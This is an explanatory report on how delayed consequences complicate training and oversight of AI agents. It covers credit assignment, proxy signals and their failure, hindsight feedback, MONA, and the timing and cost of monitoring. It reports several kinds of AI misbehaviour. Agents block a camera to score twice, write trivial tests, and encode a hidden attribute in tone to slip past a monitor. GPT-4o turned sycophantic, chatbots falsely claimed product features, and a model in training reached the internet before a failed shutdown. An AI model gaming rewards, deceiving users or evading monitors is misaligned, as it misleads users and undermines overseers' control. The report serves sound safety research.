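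GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, runs the same task several times and subtracts the group's average score from each run's score. If two of eight runs succeed, every token in those two gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. In a failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible turns after it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that training then reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs.

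These errors average out over enough runs, but this can take a very large number of them. Suppose the right choice at one turn raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. If the only evidence is whether the run succeeded, the agent needs about 20,000 runs with each choice for the difference to be twice its standard error. An agent that rarely succeeds may get no signal. At a success rate of 5%, all eight runs in a group fail about 66% of the time. When that happens, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

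Agents trained this way can also fall into what other researchers call an echo trap, repeating the same tool call with the same inputs because training can't distinguish the productive call from its repetitions. The single score works better when a model solves a mathematics problem in one response, partly because software or another model can often check each line of the solution. It is much harder to check halfway through a run whether a web search was a good idea.

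### Dividing the credit between turns

One remedy is to compare individual turns instead of whole runs. GiGPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, compares the actions taken when several runs reach the same state. If three runs reach the same page of search results, and the agent succeeds in the two where it chooses product A but fails in the one where it chooses B, then A gets a credit of 1/3 and B gets −2/3. The method needs no extra model, but the runs have to pass through identical states, which is common in a simulated kitchen but rare on the open web.

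Each comparison also rests on only a few runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes turn-level credit with the score of the whole run, giving more weight to turn-level credit where the model was less certain of its response. A method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) creates more comparisons. When an action succeeds in one run, the software tries it from a matching point in another run and lets both versions continue.

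*Hindsight* methods start from the result and look back. *GraphHCA* (2026) traces them to a 2019 method that compares how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it took that action in runs with a given outcome. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

If an agent phones the supplier in 20% of all runs from some state but in 40% of the successful ones, runs in which it phones succeed at twice the average rate for that state. Newer versions of this method use a language model to read the finished run and estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one turn. This avoids repeating real actions, but the credit is only as accurate as the model's estimate.

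Zhang shows that a written record may not be enough even to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent offers a discount exactly when a hidden signal appears, which is half the time, and every customer renews. The customers who got a discount might otherwise have left. Or they might have stayed anyway, and a discount would have driven the others away. Both explanations fit the record, so no method that uses only the record can choose between them. To find out, someone would have to withhold the discount from a few customers who show the signal and offer it to a few who don't.

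The third approach trains a separate *critic*, a model that estimates the value of each state as in TD learning. Once trained, the critic can score a turn immediately. AgentPRM trains its critic with TD updates because Monte Carlo estimates would require restarting the environment at every turn and playing each run to the end several times. It reports that this made training eight times as sample-efficient. SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent will not have when it is deployed, such as the correct answer. But a critic usually has to be trained again for each environment, and the agent picks up the critic's errors.

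These approaches can't be ranked from the published results because, as Zhang points out, the studies differ in their models, tasks and computing budgets. Only nine of the 27 papers on agents that Zhang checked in full reported repeated training runs. The most reliable evidence comes from restoring the exact state before a turn, trying two actions and comparing the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. Developers can do this in a simulator or a test copy of a program, but not after an agent has sent a message to a real customer.

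### What better credit gains in practice

Huo and colleagues tested a method called EFCA on two standard tasks. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores by text command, in at most 50 steps. In WebShop, it has up to 30 steps to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated website. EFCA adjusts the credit for each step using the environment's immediate reply, so "You pick up…" raises the credit and "Nothing happens" lowers it. It also reduces the credit when several steps in a row bring no progress.

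The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (learned critic) | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO (one score per run) | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO (compares matching states) | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
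| GraphGPO (another step-level method) | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| EFCA | 95.3 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 78.9 |

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld comes from adding comparisons between steps. Moving from GRPO to GiGPO adds 13 points for the smaller model and 11 for the larger, while EFCA adds only a further 4.4 and 1.8. On WebShop the differences are smaller, and GraphGPO completes more tasks than EFCA. The figures for the older methods come from the GraphGPO paper, so Huo and colleagues did not run all the methods side by side. PPO's low scores also show that a learned critic can do worse than no critic.

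EFCA multiplies a step's original return by a weight. If a failed run has a return of zero, its useful steps still get zero, so the method mainly helps with useless steps in successful runs. It also needs immediate feedback from the environment, which an agent wouldn't get in March from a customer who will cancel in September.

Selvakumar also tried the bookmarking idea on a language model agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The statistical test was impractical there, so the method gave more credit to tool calls that change something, such as sending a payment, than to those that only read. The agent succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for a baseline that gave every token in a run the same credit. This is a large gain from a simple rule, but each version was trained only once, and Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration, not as statistical confirmation.

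### Delay in steps and delay in clock time

All of these methods measure delay in steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) likewise defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or interactions it requires. By that definition, the ten-step complaint has the same horizon whether the customer renews after a second or a month.

Delay in steps and delay in clock time cause different problems for learning. Delay in steps mainly increases the computation and data needed. Once one complete episode of the chain is stored, a computer can repeat the TD updates on it 97 times in a fraction of a second, but repeating updates doesn't shorten a delay in clock time. The company has to wait a month to see how customers respond to the agent, and another month after each improvement, so it gets 12 rounds of learning a year. Handling more customers at once improves the evidence from each round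 but doesn't add rounds. Meanwhile, the agent keeps making choices, and the results it is still waiting for add to its regret.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained agents with a real delay of about a day. Every evening at 20:00, their system issued 500 questions about events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The agent searched the web and gave a probability, making four separate attempts at each question. The system stored these runs. At 20:30 the following evening it looked up the answers, added the rewards to the stored runs and trained the model on them. The reward was

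−(p − z)²

where p is the forecast and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't.

Three small open models trained for eight days. Their accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the probabilities they gave came closer to how often events happened. On a separate set of questions, some of the trained agents beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Agents can therefore learn from real outcomes that arrive a day late. With a delay of a month, the same eight rounds of training would take eight months.

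The delay also caused a loss of data, because the system discarded questions that had no available answer when it checked, on average 35.65% of them. With 500 questions and four attempts at each, that wastes about 713 of 2,000 runs a day. Han and colleagues list this waste as a limitation and leave longer delays to future work. The discarded questions may also differ from the rest, since some concerned events that had been postponed or cancelled. Similarly, a company that trained its refund agent only on outcomes that arrive within a day would keep the quick confirmations but discard most disputes.

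Unequal waiting times can distort training even when every result arrives within hours. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent to write programs that train models. Some of these programs ran for seconds and others for much longer. If two kinds of program get equal computing time, but one takes a minute to run and the other takes ten, the fast kind produces ten times as many results and so has ten times the influence on training. In one task, the agent ended up writing only programs that finished in under a second, even though slower programs performed better.

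Their correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, so that one ten-minute result counts as much as ten one-minute results. They report that the agent then stopped favouring fast solutions. The correction can't help with a program that exceeds its time limit, because such a program gives no result to multiply. *KLong* (2026) deals with tasks that can take more than 12 hours by starting with a short time limit and lengthening it in stages, so the agent learns first from what it can achieve early in a task.

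The model may also have changed by the time a delayed reward arrives. The reward then applies to choices made by an older version, which the current version might no longer make. Some training methods correct for this by giving less weight to choices the current model would rarely make. As the two versions grow more different, fewer of the old results remain useful.

### What benchmarks leave out

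Most tests of AI agents score a run when it ends. *CEO-Bench* (2026) observes that they usually stop at a target state or a single finished product. A coding agent succeeds if its change passes the software's tests that day, even if a defect in the change corrupts customer records three weeks later. According to Zhang, researchers have mostly tested credit-assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, although agents that fix software often take 50 to 100 or more.

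Business simulations cover part of this gap. *CEO-Bench* requires investments that pay off much later, whereas an agent in Vending-Bench can earn money fairly steadily. In the online shop of *MerchantBench*, the best of eight models finished the year with 27.3% of human participants' net assets.

In these simulations the model usually doesn't change during a run, so it can learn from a late result only if it still has a record of what it did. *YC-Bench* (2026), which simulates a year at a start-up, shows the agent only its most recent 20 turns. An agent that doesn't write down which clients cheated it accepts work from them again. Coping with delay therefore requires good memory as well as good credit assignment.

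A simulated year passes far faster than a real one, which makes such tests practical, but it contains only the consequences that its designers programmed. To find others, developers have to keep records of real runs and score them again later. Han and colleagues' daily benchmark does this on a small scale, waiting two days for answers so that fewer are missing. A benchmark based on subscription renewals would have to wait at least a month, and by then the developer might have replaced the model being tested.

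## Can a quick signal stand in for a late result?

A company that can't wait a month to see whether customers renew can score its agent on something it learns sooner, such as the customer's rating at the end of the chat. An early measurement used in place of a consequence not yet known is called a *proxy signal*. Other examples are Google's preliminary cost signals and RUDDER's forecast of the final return.

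Developers use proxies because they have to make the next decision before the real result arrives. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months, but they care most about results over a quarter or a year. Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A person can compare two answers in a minute, but the effects of following the advice in them may not appear until after training has ended.

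### When a proxy is valid

In 1989, the statistician Prentice proposed a strict test for medical trials, where doctors may use the size of a tumour as a proxy for survival. Once the proxy is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must give no further information about the late result:

P(late result | proxy, action) = P(late result | proxy)

A quick signal can stand in for a late result if the action affects the result only through the signal and nothing else affects both. Few signals meet this criterion, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

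Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, make the test easier to meet by combining several proxies. They use two sets of data. An experiment shows how the action changes the proxies, and older records, which need not include the action, show what late result usually follows each combination of proxies. The *surrogate index* is the late result that the records predict:

index(s) = average late result among past cases with proxies s

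The estimated effect of an action is the difference it makes to the average index. This estimate is correct if the experiment assigned the action at random (or as good as randomly), the proxies together pass Prentice's test, and the link between the proxies and the late result is the same in the experiment as in the older records.

Suppose customers ask the complaints agent about a late refund. The agent can promise that the money will arrive tomorrow, or it can say truthfully that it will take ten days. In the company's records, 80% of customers who were satisfied at the end of the chat renewed, compared with 40% of the others.

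| | "Tomorrow" | "Ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| Customers satisfied at the end of the chat | 90% | 70% |
| Renewals predicted from satisfaction | 76% | 68% |
| Satisfied customers who complain again | 70% | 20% |
| Satisfied customers who renew | 55% | 80% |
| Actual renewals | 53.5% | 68% |

The false promise scores 8 points higher on the proxy, but the honest answer leads to a renewal rate 14.5 points higher. Prentice's test fails because satisfied customers renew at different rates depending on what the agent told them. The false promise also affects renewals in a way the proxy doesn't capture, because the promised money doesn't arrive.

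The company can repair the index by adding a second proxy, whether the customer complains again within two weeks. Suppose its records show that satisfied customers renewed 90% of the time if they didn't complain again and 40% of the time if they did. The index for the false promise is then 0.9 × (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%) + 0.1 × 40% = 53.5%, which is correct. But the company now has to wait two weeks instead of a few minutes.

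A proxy can also fail because something else influences both it and the late result. Loyal customers may give high ratings and also renew regardless of what the agent does. If loyalty explained the whole gap between 80% and 40%, an agent that raised satisfaction from 70% to 80% would gain no renewals, although the index would predict a four-point increase. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, a music service, which showed that estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased, even with elaborate statistical controls, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

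Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California that had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the programme's real effect on employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual late results, because the prediction leaves out chance events in later years that have nothing to do with the programme. The smaller error can mislead, since it doesn't account for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

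Checking Prentice's test requires at least some late results for people whose treatment is known. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched late results in several studies. For agents, this means a company has to let some trials run to the end, even if it bases most decisions on the proxy.

### How often quick signals mislead

The workshop participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But two months is still short, and Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce.

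Most of the reported reversals involve changes to the quality of what users see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar content. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more time there than users who still got every notification.

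*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that the choice of proxy matters as well as its speed. The study field-tested ways of choosing which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from the real 18-month effect. A targeting policy based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

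A proxy that has worked for years can fail once someone tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises without users becoming more attached to the service, so it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

Reinforcement learning optimises a proxy much harder than a product team does, because training searches for whatever behaviour raises the score. The 95% agreement at Netflix is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to train on. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening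 Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between quick ratings and real benefit, and tried to close it without waiting for the real outcome. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated consequence before giving a rating.

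Chatbots were trained to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, read the chatbot's advice and bought one product or none. In the RLHF condition, it compared two conversations immediately after this decision. In the hindsight condition, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

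The measure of real benefit was 0 if a shopper bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. With one model and training method, immediate feedback produced near-perfect ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a real benefit of −0.71, so shoppers would have done better to ignore the chatbot and buy nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18.

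Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each of ten shopping scenarios had 20 people, ten for each chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
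|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The second ratings differ by more than a point. However, the participants shopped to meet requirements they had been given, made no real purchases, and learned the outcome within the same session. The study shows that ratings improve when people know the consequence, but not that a simulator can predict a consequence that takes months.

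The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors. If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still lacks it, and the shopper's rating falls. When the small chatbot's own model did the simulating, the real benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. But a simulator can only reveal consequences that somebody has thought to include. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which using AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. Simulating the outcome of one conversation would miss an effect that builds up over hundreds of them.

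*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined how training on immediate feedback had changed the chatbots. When one model had no information about whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its statements, so its statements mostly stopped reflecting those estimates. This helps explain why immediate feedback fails, but it isn't an independent test of the remedy.

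Other researchers have used hindsight without retraining the model. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, the software gives the agent a summary of its past commitments and their outcomes, along with figures such as its number of false alarms. These are real outcomes, but the agent can use them only after they arrive. For chatbots, Denton and colleagues report that evidence about long-term effects still rarely reaches the people who choose training objectives and data. This evidence is slow to collect and hard to trace to a particular behaviour of the model.

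### Rewarding the overseer's forecast

Waiting for real outcomes can also be a mistake, because an agent may learn to produce them by cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that leaves later outcomes out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent's reward for each step is

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later

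and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, including any step that disabled a check.

One of the three MONA experiments shows this in a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. With ordinary training, the second point reinforces the step that blocked the camera. With MONA, that step loses the agent 0.01 and earns no approval, since the overseer sees no use in it. In the neural-network version, agents cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA, according to results that Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recovered from the published data.

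The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, so its score rose while its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. Training with MONA led to a lower score but better programs.

In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA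 model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model can still flatter the user in a single answer, or write a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down.

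Ordinary forecasting errors cause a similar loss. Suppose the overseer of the complaints agent thinks that asking customers an extra question wastes their time, when it raises renewals by five points. An agent trained with MONA will learn not to ask, however many customers renew. In the grid world, adding random noise to the forecasts meant that the agent had to take more future steps into account to do the task well. Looking further ahead also made cheating more likely, although even with heavy noise there was a setting that gave good performance without cheating.

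Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% for the perfect overseer. This gap probably overstates how much imperfect forecasts reduce performance. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the low figure to too little training.

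Correcting the overseer's forecasts with real outcomes can bring the cheating back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model, the agent learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries. The researchers therefore criticise the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues use, and prefer to rely on forecasts and deal with flattery in other ways.

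The two results are compatible because the chatbot in the shopping task could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, while the agent's text in the loan task shaped the outcome being scored. Hindsight is safer than a forecast unless the agent can influence how the outcome is measured, in which case the forecast is safer. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which were far less capable than today's agents, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

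### When no news looks like good news

Instead of choosing a proxy, an operator may count the results that have arrived so far. This treats a missing result as a definite "no", and the error is largest for the most recent actions.

Advertisers want to predict how many clicks on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, called a *conversion*, but people often buy days after they click. A system that learns from today's records counts a click as a failure if the purchase hasn't happened yet. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, call the resulting difference between the training data and reality a feedback shift.

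Suppose 10% of clicks on an advertisement lead to a purchase, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages five days. Two days after the click, 1 − e^(−2/5), or 33%, of the purchases have happened, so the advertisement seems to convert only 3.3% of clicks. An equally good advertisement whose clicks are 20 days old seems to convert 9.8%. An agent that moved money to the advertisement with the higher apparent rate would keep abandoning new ones before their results came in.

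*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes the main corrections. Chapelle's delayed feedback model, published in 2014, borrows from the statistics of survival times and estimates the conversion rate and the delay together. With conversion rate p and average delay m, the probability of seeing no purchase t days after a click is

(1 − p) + p · e^(−t/m)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy but haven't yet. The method chooses the p and m that best fit all the clicks, including those still waiting. In the example, a two-day-old click without a purchase still has a 6.9% chance of leading to one:

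0.1 × e^(−0.4) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.069

Real delays may not follow an exponential distribution. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimated the shape of the delay from the data and predicted conversions better on a real dataset. Yasui and Fujita instead change the weight of each record. If a third of purchases have arrived after two days, each of those purchases counts about three times, and each click without a purchase counts slightly less than once. Their method beat an existing one on stored data and in live use.

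Another approach suits systems that learn continuously. It immediately records every click as negative, then adds a second, positive record if the customer buys. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, 100 clicks eventually produce 100 negative records and 10 positive ones, so the apparent rate b is 10/110, or 9.1%. The system can recover the true rate as b/(1 − b).

When the late result is bad news, recent actions look better than they are. Suppose a company replaces the agent that makes 200 consumer debits a day. The old agent got 0.5% of debits wrong, and the new one gets 1% wrong. Customers take an average of 30 days to complain, again with exponential delays. After a week, the new agent has made 1,400 debits, 14 of them wrong, but the company can expect only about 1.5 complaints. That looks like an error rate of 0.11%, so the worse agent appears to have less than a quarter of the old one's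 error rate.

Adjusting for the delay removes this bias. Given their ages, the 1,400 debits provide only as much evidence as about 151 debits whose complaints have all arrived, so the expected 1.5 complaints imply an error rate of 1%. But the adjustment doesn't add evidence. The company has a 22% chance of receiving no complaints that week, which would be consistent with an error rate as high as 2%.

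The company could also compare the new agent's first week with the old agent's first week, counting only the complaints that had arrived by the same point. This requires no model of the delay, but both approaches assume that customers complain as quickly about one agent as about the other. If the new agent sends less noticeable receipts, customers will take longer to notice its mistakes, and it will again look better than it is. A delay model fitted to 30 days of records also has no data on complaints that take longer than that, such as a debit disputed on day 59.

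## Which kinds of oversight work when consequences show up late?

A company whose agent makes a wrong debit today may not hear about it for 59 days, but it has to oversee the agent in the meantime. It can check each action before it takes effect, monitor the agent while it works, review the record afterwards, or limit how much the agent may do in total. The table compares these methods and shows how late a consequence can appear before each one stops being useful.

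| Method | What it can observe | How fast it can stop the agent | Delay it can tolerate | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | The proposed action and the agent's history | Immediately, before the commit point | Any, because it doesn't use the result | Harm that doesn't show in the action itself |
| Monitoring during a run | Actions, tool replies and the model's written reasoning | Seconds to hours | Until the run ends | What the agent did before the alarm |
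| Review after a run | The whole record, plus any results that have arrived | Too late for that run | As long as the records exist | Harm whose reversal window has closed |
| Limit on total activity | A running count of actions, money or unknown results | Immediately, at the limit | Any | Harm below the limit, even from a single action |

The retailer's refund agent makes 4 refunds a minute and gets one in fifty wrong by $15. Checking for a matching return before each payment would have blocked the wrong refunds. A monitor that alerts on the third refund without a return would have stopped the agent after about 38 minutes, with $45 lost. A limit of 500 unconfirmed refunds would have stopped it after 125 minutes, with $150 lost. A review at midnight would have found 72 wrong refunds, with $1,080 lost. The bookkeeper stopped the agent after 26 hours, when it had lost $1,872.

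The comparison changes if the fault is hidden at first. Suppose some customers send back empty boxes, and the warehouse opens parcels a week after they arrive. Every refund now has a matching return, so the check approves it, the monitor flags nothing, and the midnight review finds nothing wrong. The limit still works only if the retailer counts a refund as unconfirmed until the warehouse has opened the parcel. If the retailer relies on the bank's confirmation instead, the agent gets a new allowance every day while the losses continue.

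### When there is time to check first

An agent's action typically takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, so whether a check slows the agent too much depends mostly on who or what does the checking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that compares each proposed action with a set of rules and reaches a decision in less than ten microseconds (millionths of a second). A language model needs seconds. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median stretch of model output took 5.7 seconds. A person might need half a minute to check an action.

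| Who checks, and how long it takes | Effect on a 0.1-second action | Effect on a 5-second action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, 5 microseconds | 0.005% longer | 0.0001% longer |
| Language model, 5.7 seconds | 58 times as long | 2.1 times as long |
| Person, 30 seconds | 301 times as long | 7 times as long |

Rules are fast enough to run on every action. But Tallam's figure covers only the decision, in a reference program that nobody has yet tested on a live agent benchmark. A rule that depends on whether the customer has returned the goods also requires a lookup. A 10-millisecond lookup would take 2,000 times as long as the decision, but it would add only 10% to a 0.1-second action.

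A language model is too slow to check every quick action, but it can check the rare ones that matter most. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Having a second model check only those would add about 0.05 seconds per action, averaged over all actions. Simple rules can pick out many of them, such as payments and outgoing messages.

Even a fast check can miss harm, because harm often comes from a combination of actions that are each allowed. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send e-mail, but it shouldn't e-mail outsiders after reading the file. Tallam argues that most existing authorisation software can't enforce this rule, because it decides each request separately and keeps no memory of the session. A useful check needs the agent's history and preferably its plan, so that it can reject a harmful sequence before the first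 step.

Delegation causes a similar problem. Suppose a manager who may approve refunds of up to $500 instructs an agent with a limit of $200, and that agent calls another whose own limit is $1,000. Software that checks only the last agent's limit would allow a refund of $1,000. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the permissions that everyone before it in the chain also has, so the limit stays at $200.

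Tallam also lets the checking software do more than allow or refuse an action. It can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action, undo an earlier one, or defer the action until some condition is met. Deferral suits late consequences well. For example, the software could hold a large refund until the warehouse has opened the parcel, while letting small refunds through at once. But rules like these govern only what the agent is permitted to do, and a permitted message can still offend a customer, who then cancels six months later.

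### What OpenAI's timings measure

A monitor can catch faults that no rule anticipated, because it follows the whole run. This matters more in long runs because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains, a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. When OpenAI's staff tried a long-running model internally, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, and it also uses a monitor that follows the full run and can pause the session and alert the user.

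OpenAI published several timings for its internal oversight in 2026. They measure different intervals, so the drop from half an hour to half a minute doesn't show steady progress.

| Date | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A coding session ends | The monitor has reviewed the session | 30 minutes |
| August | The monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity | Staff receive an alert | 30 minutes |
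| August | Staff receive a top-priority alert | Staff clear it or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| November | Someone decides to stop a job | The model's output stops | 35 seconds |

In March, OpenAI was reviewing its internal coding agents only after they had finished. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, the review could come 200 minutes after the action. At 2.5 tool calls a minute, the agent would make about 425 more calls before the session ended.

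The August figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes monitoring during the run. If the detectors catch the same action within five minutes, staff should have an alert 35 minutes after the action. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By then 65 minutes have passed, enough time for about 160 more calls. The pause rule applies when the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, so a less serious fault could continue for longer.

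The November figure covers only the last step. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the example, the output would stop by 65 minutes and 35 seconds. The earlier figures didn't include this step, so comparing 35 seconds with 30 minutes would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had become about 50 times as fast.

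Stopping a training run can take much longer than detecting a problem, as an incident on 20 September shows. A model in training accessed an outside internet service that it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to 吴's report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

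Detection therefore took less than a tenth of the roughly 165-minute total. Making the monitor twice as fast would have saved seven or eight minutes. If the reviewers had decided to stop the run as soon as they looked, a working 35-second halt could have ended it less than 19 minutes after the event. At 2.5 calls a minute, a single agent would make about 46 calls in that time, and about 410 in 165 minutes. Training usually runs many copies of a model at once, which would multiply both numbers.

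OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop producing output, on the same principle as an agent that halts on an error it can't resolve. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room interrupts healthy research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an OpenAI training job now also stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

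Thirty-five seconds is short for one agent, which would make one or two calls in that time. A thousand agents would make nearly 1,500.

### What monitoring costs, and what it leaves out

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring models took roughly 20% as much compute as running them, though the share varied a lot between jobs. Suppose the refund agent's computing costs 2 cents per action. At 20%, monitoring would add 0.4 cents per action, or about $23 a day. If it cut the exposure window from 26 hours to one, it would save $1,800 each time the agent developed a fault like the one above. Monitoring would pay for itself if such faults occurred more often than once every 78 days.

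OpenAI runs small detectors on a model's internal activity at every token it produces, and passes only suspicious cases to more thorough and expensive systems. This costs much less than having a powerful model examine everything. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before a human response: the small detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

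Layers also keep false alarms from stopping too much work. If every alarm stopped the run, a detector that raised one false alarm per million tokens would stop about 12% of healthy runs of 131,000 tokens, the average length in one set-up for fixing software bugs. The later layers are meant to clear such alarms, but they take time, which is partly why OpenAI's target for alerting staff was half an hour rather than a few seconds.

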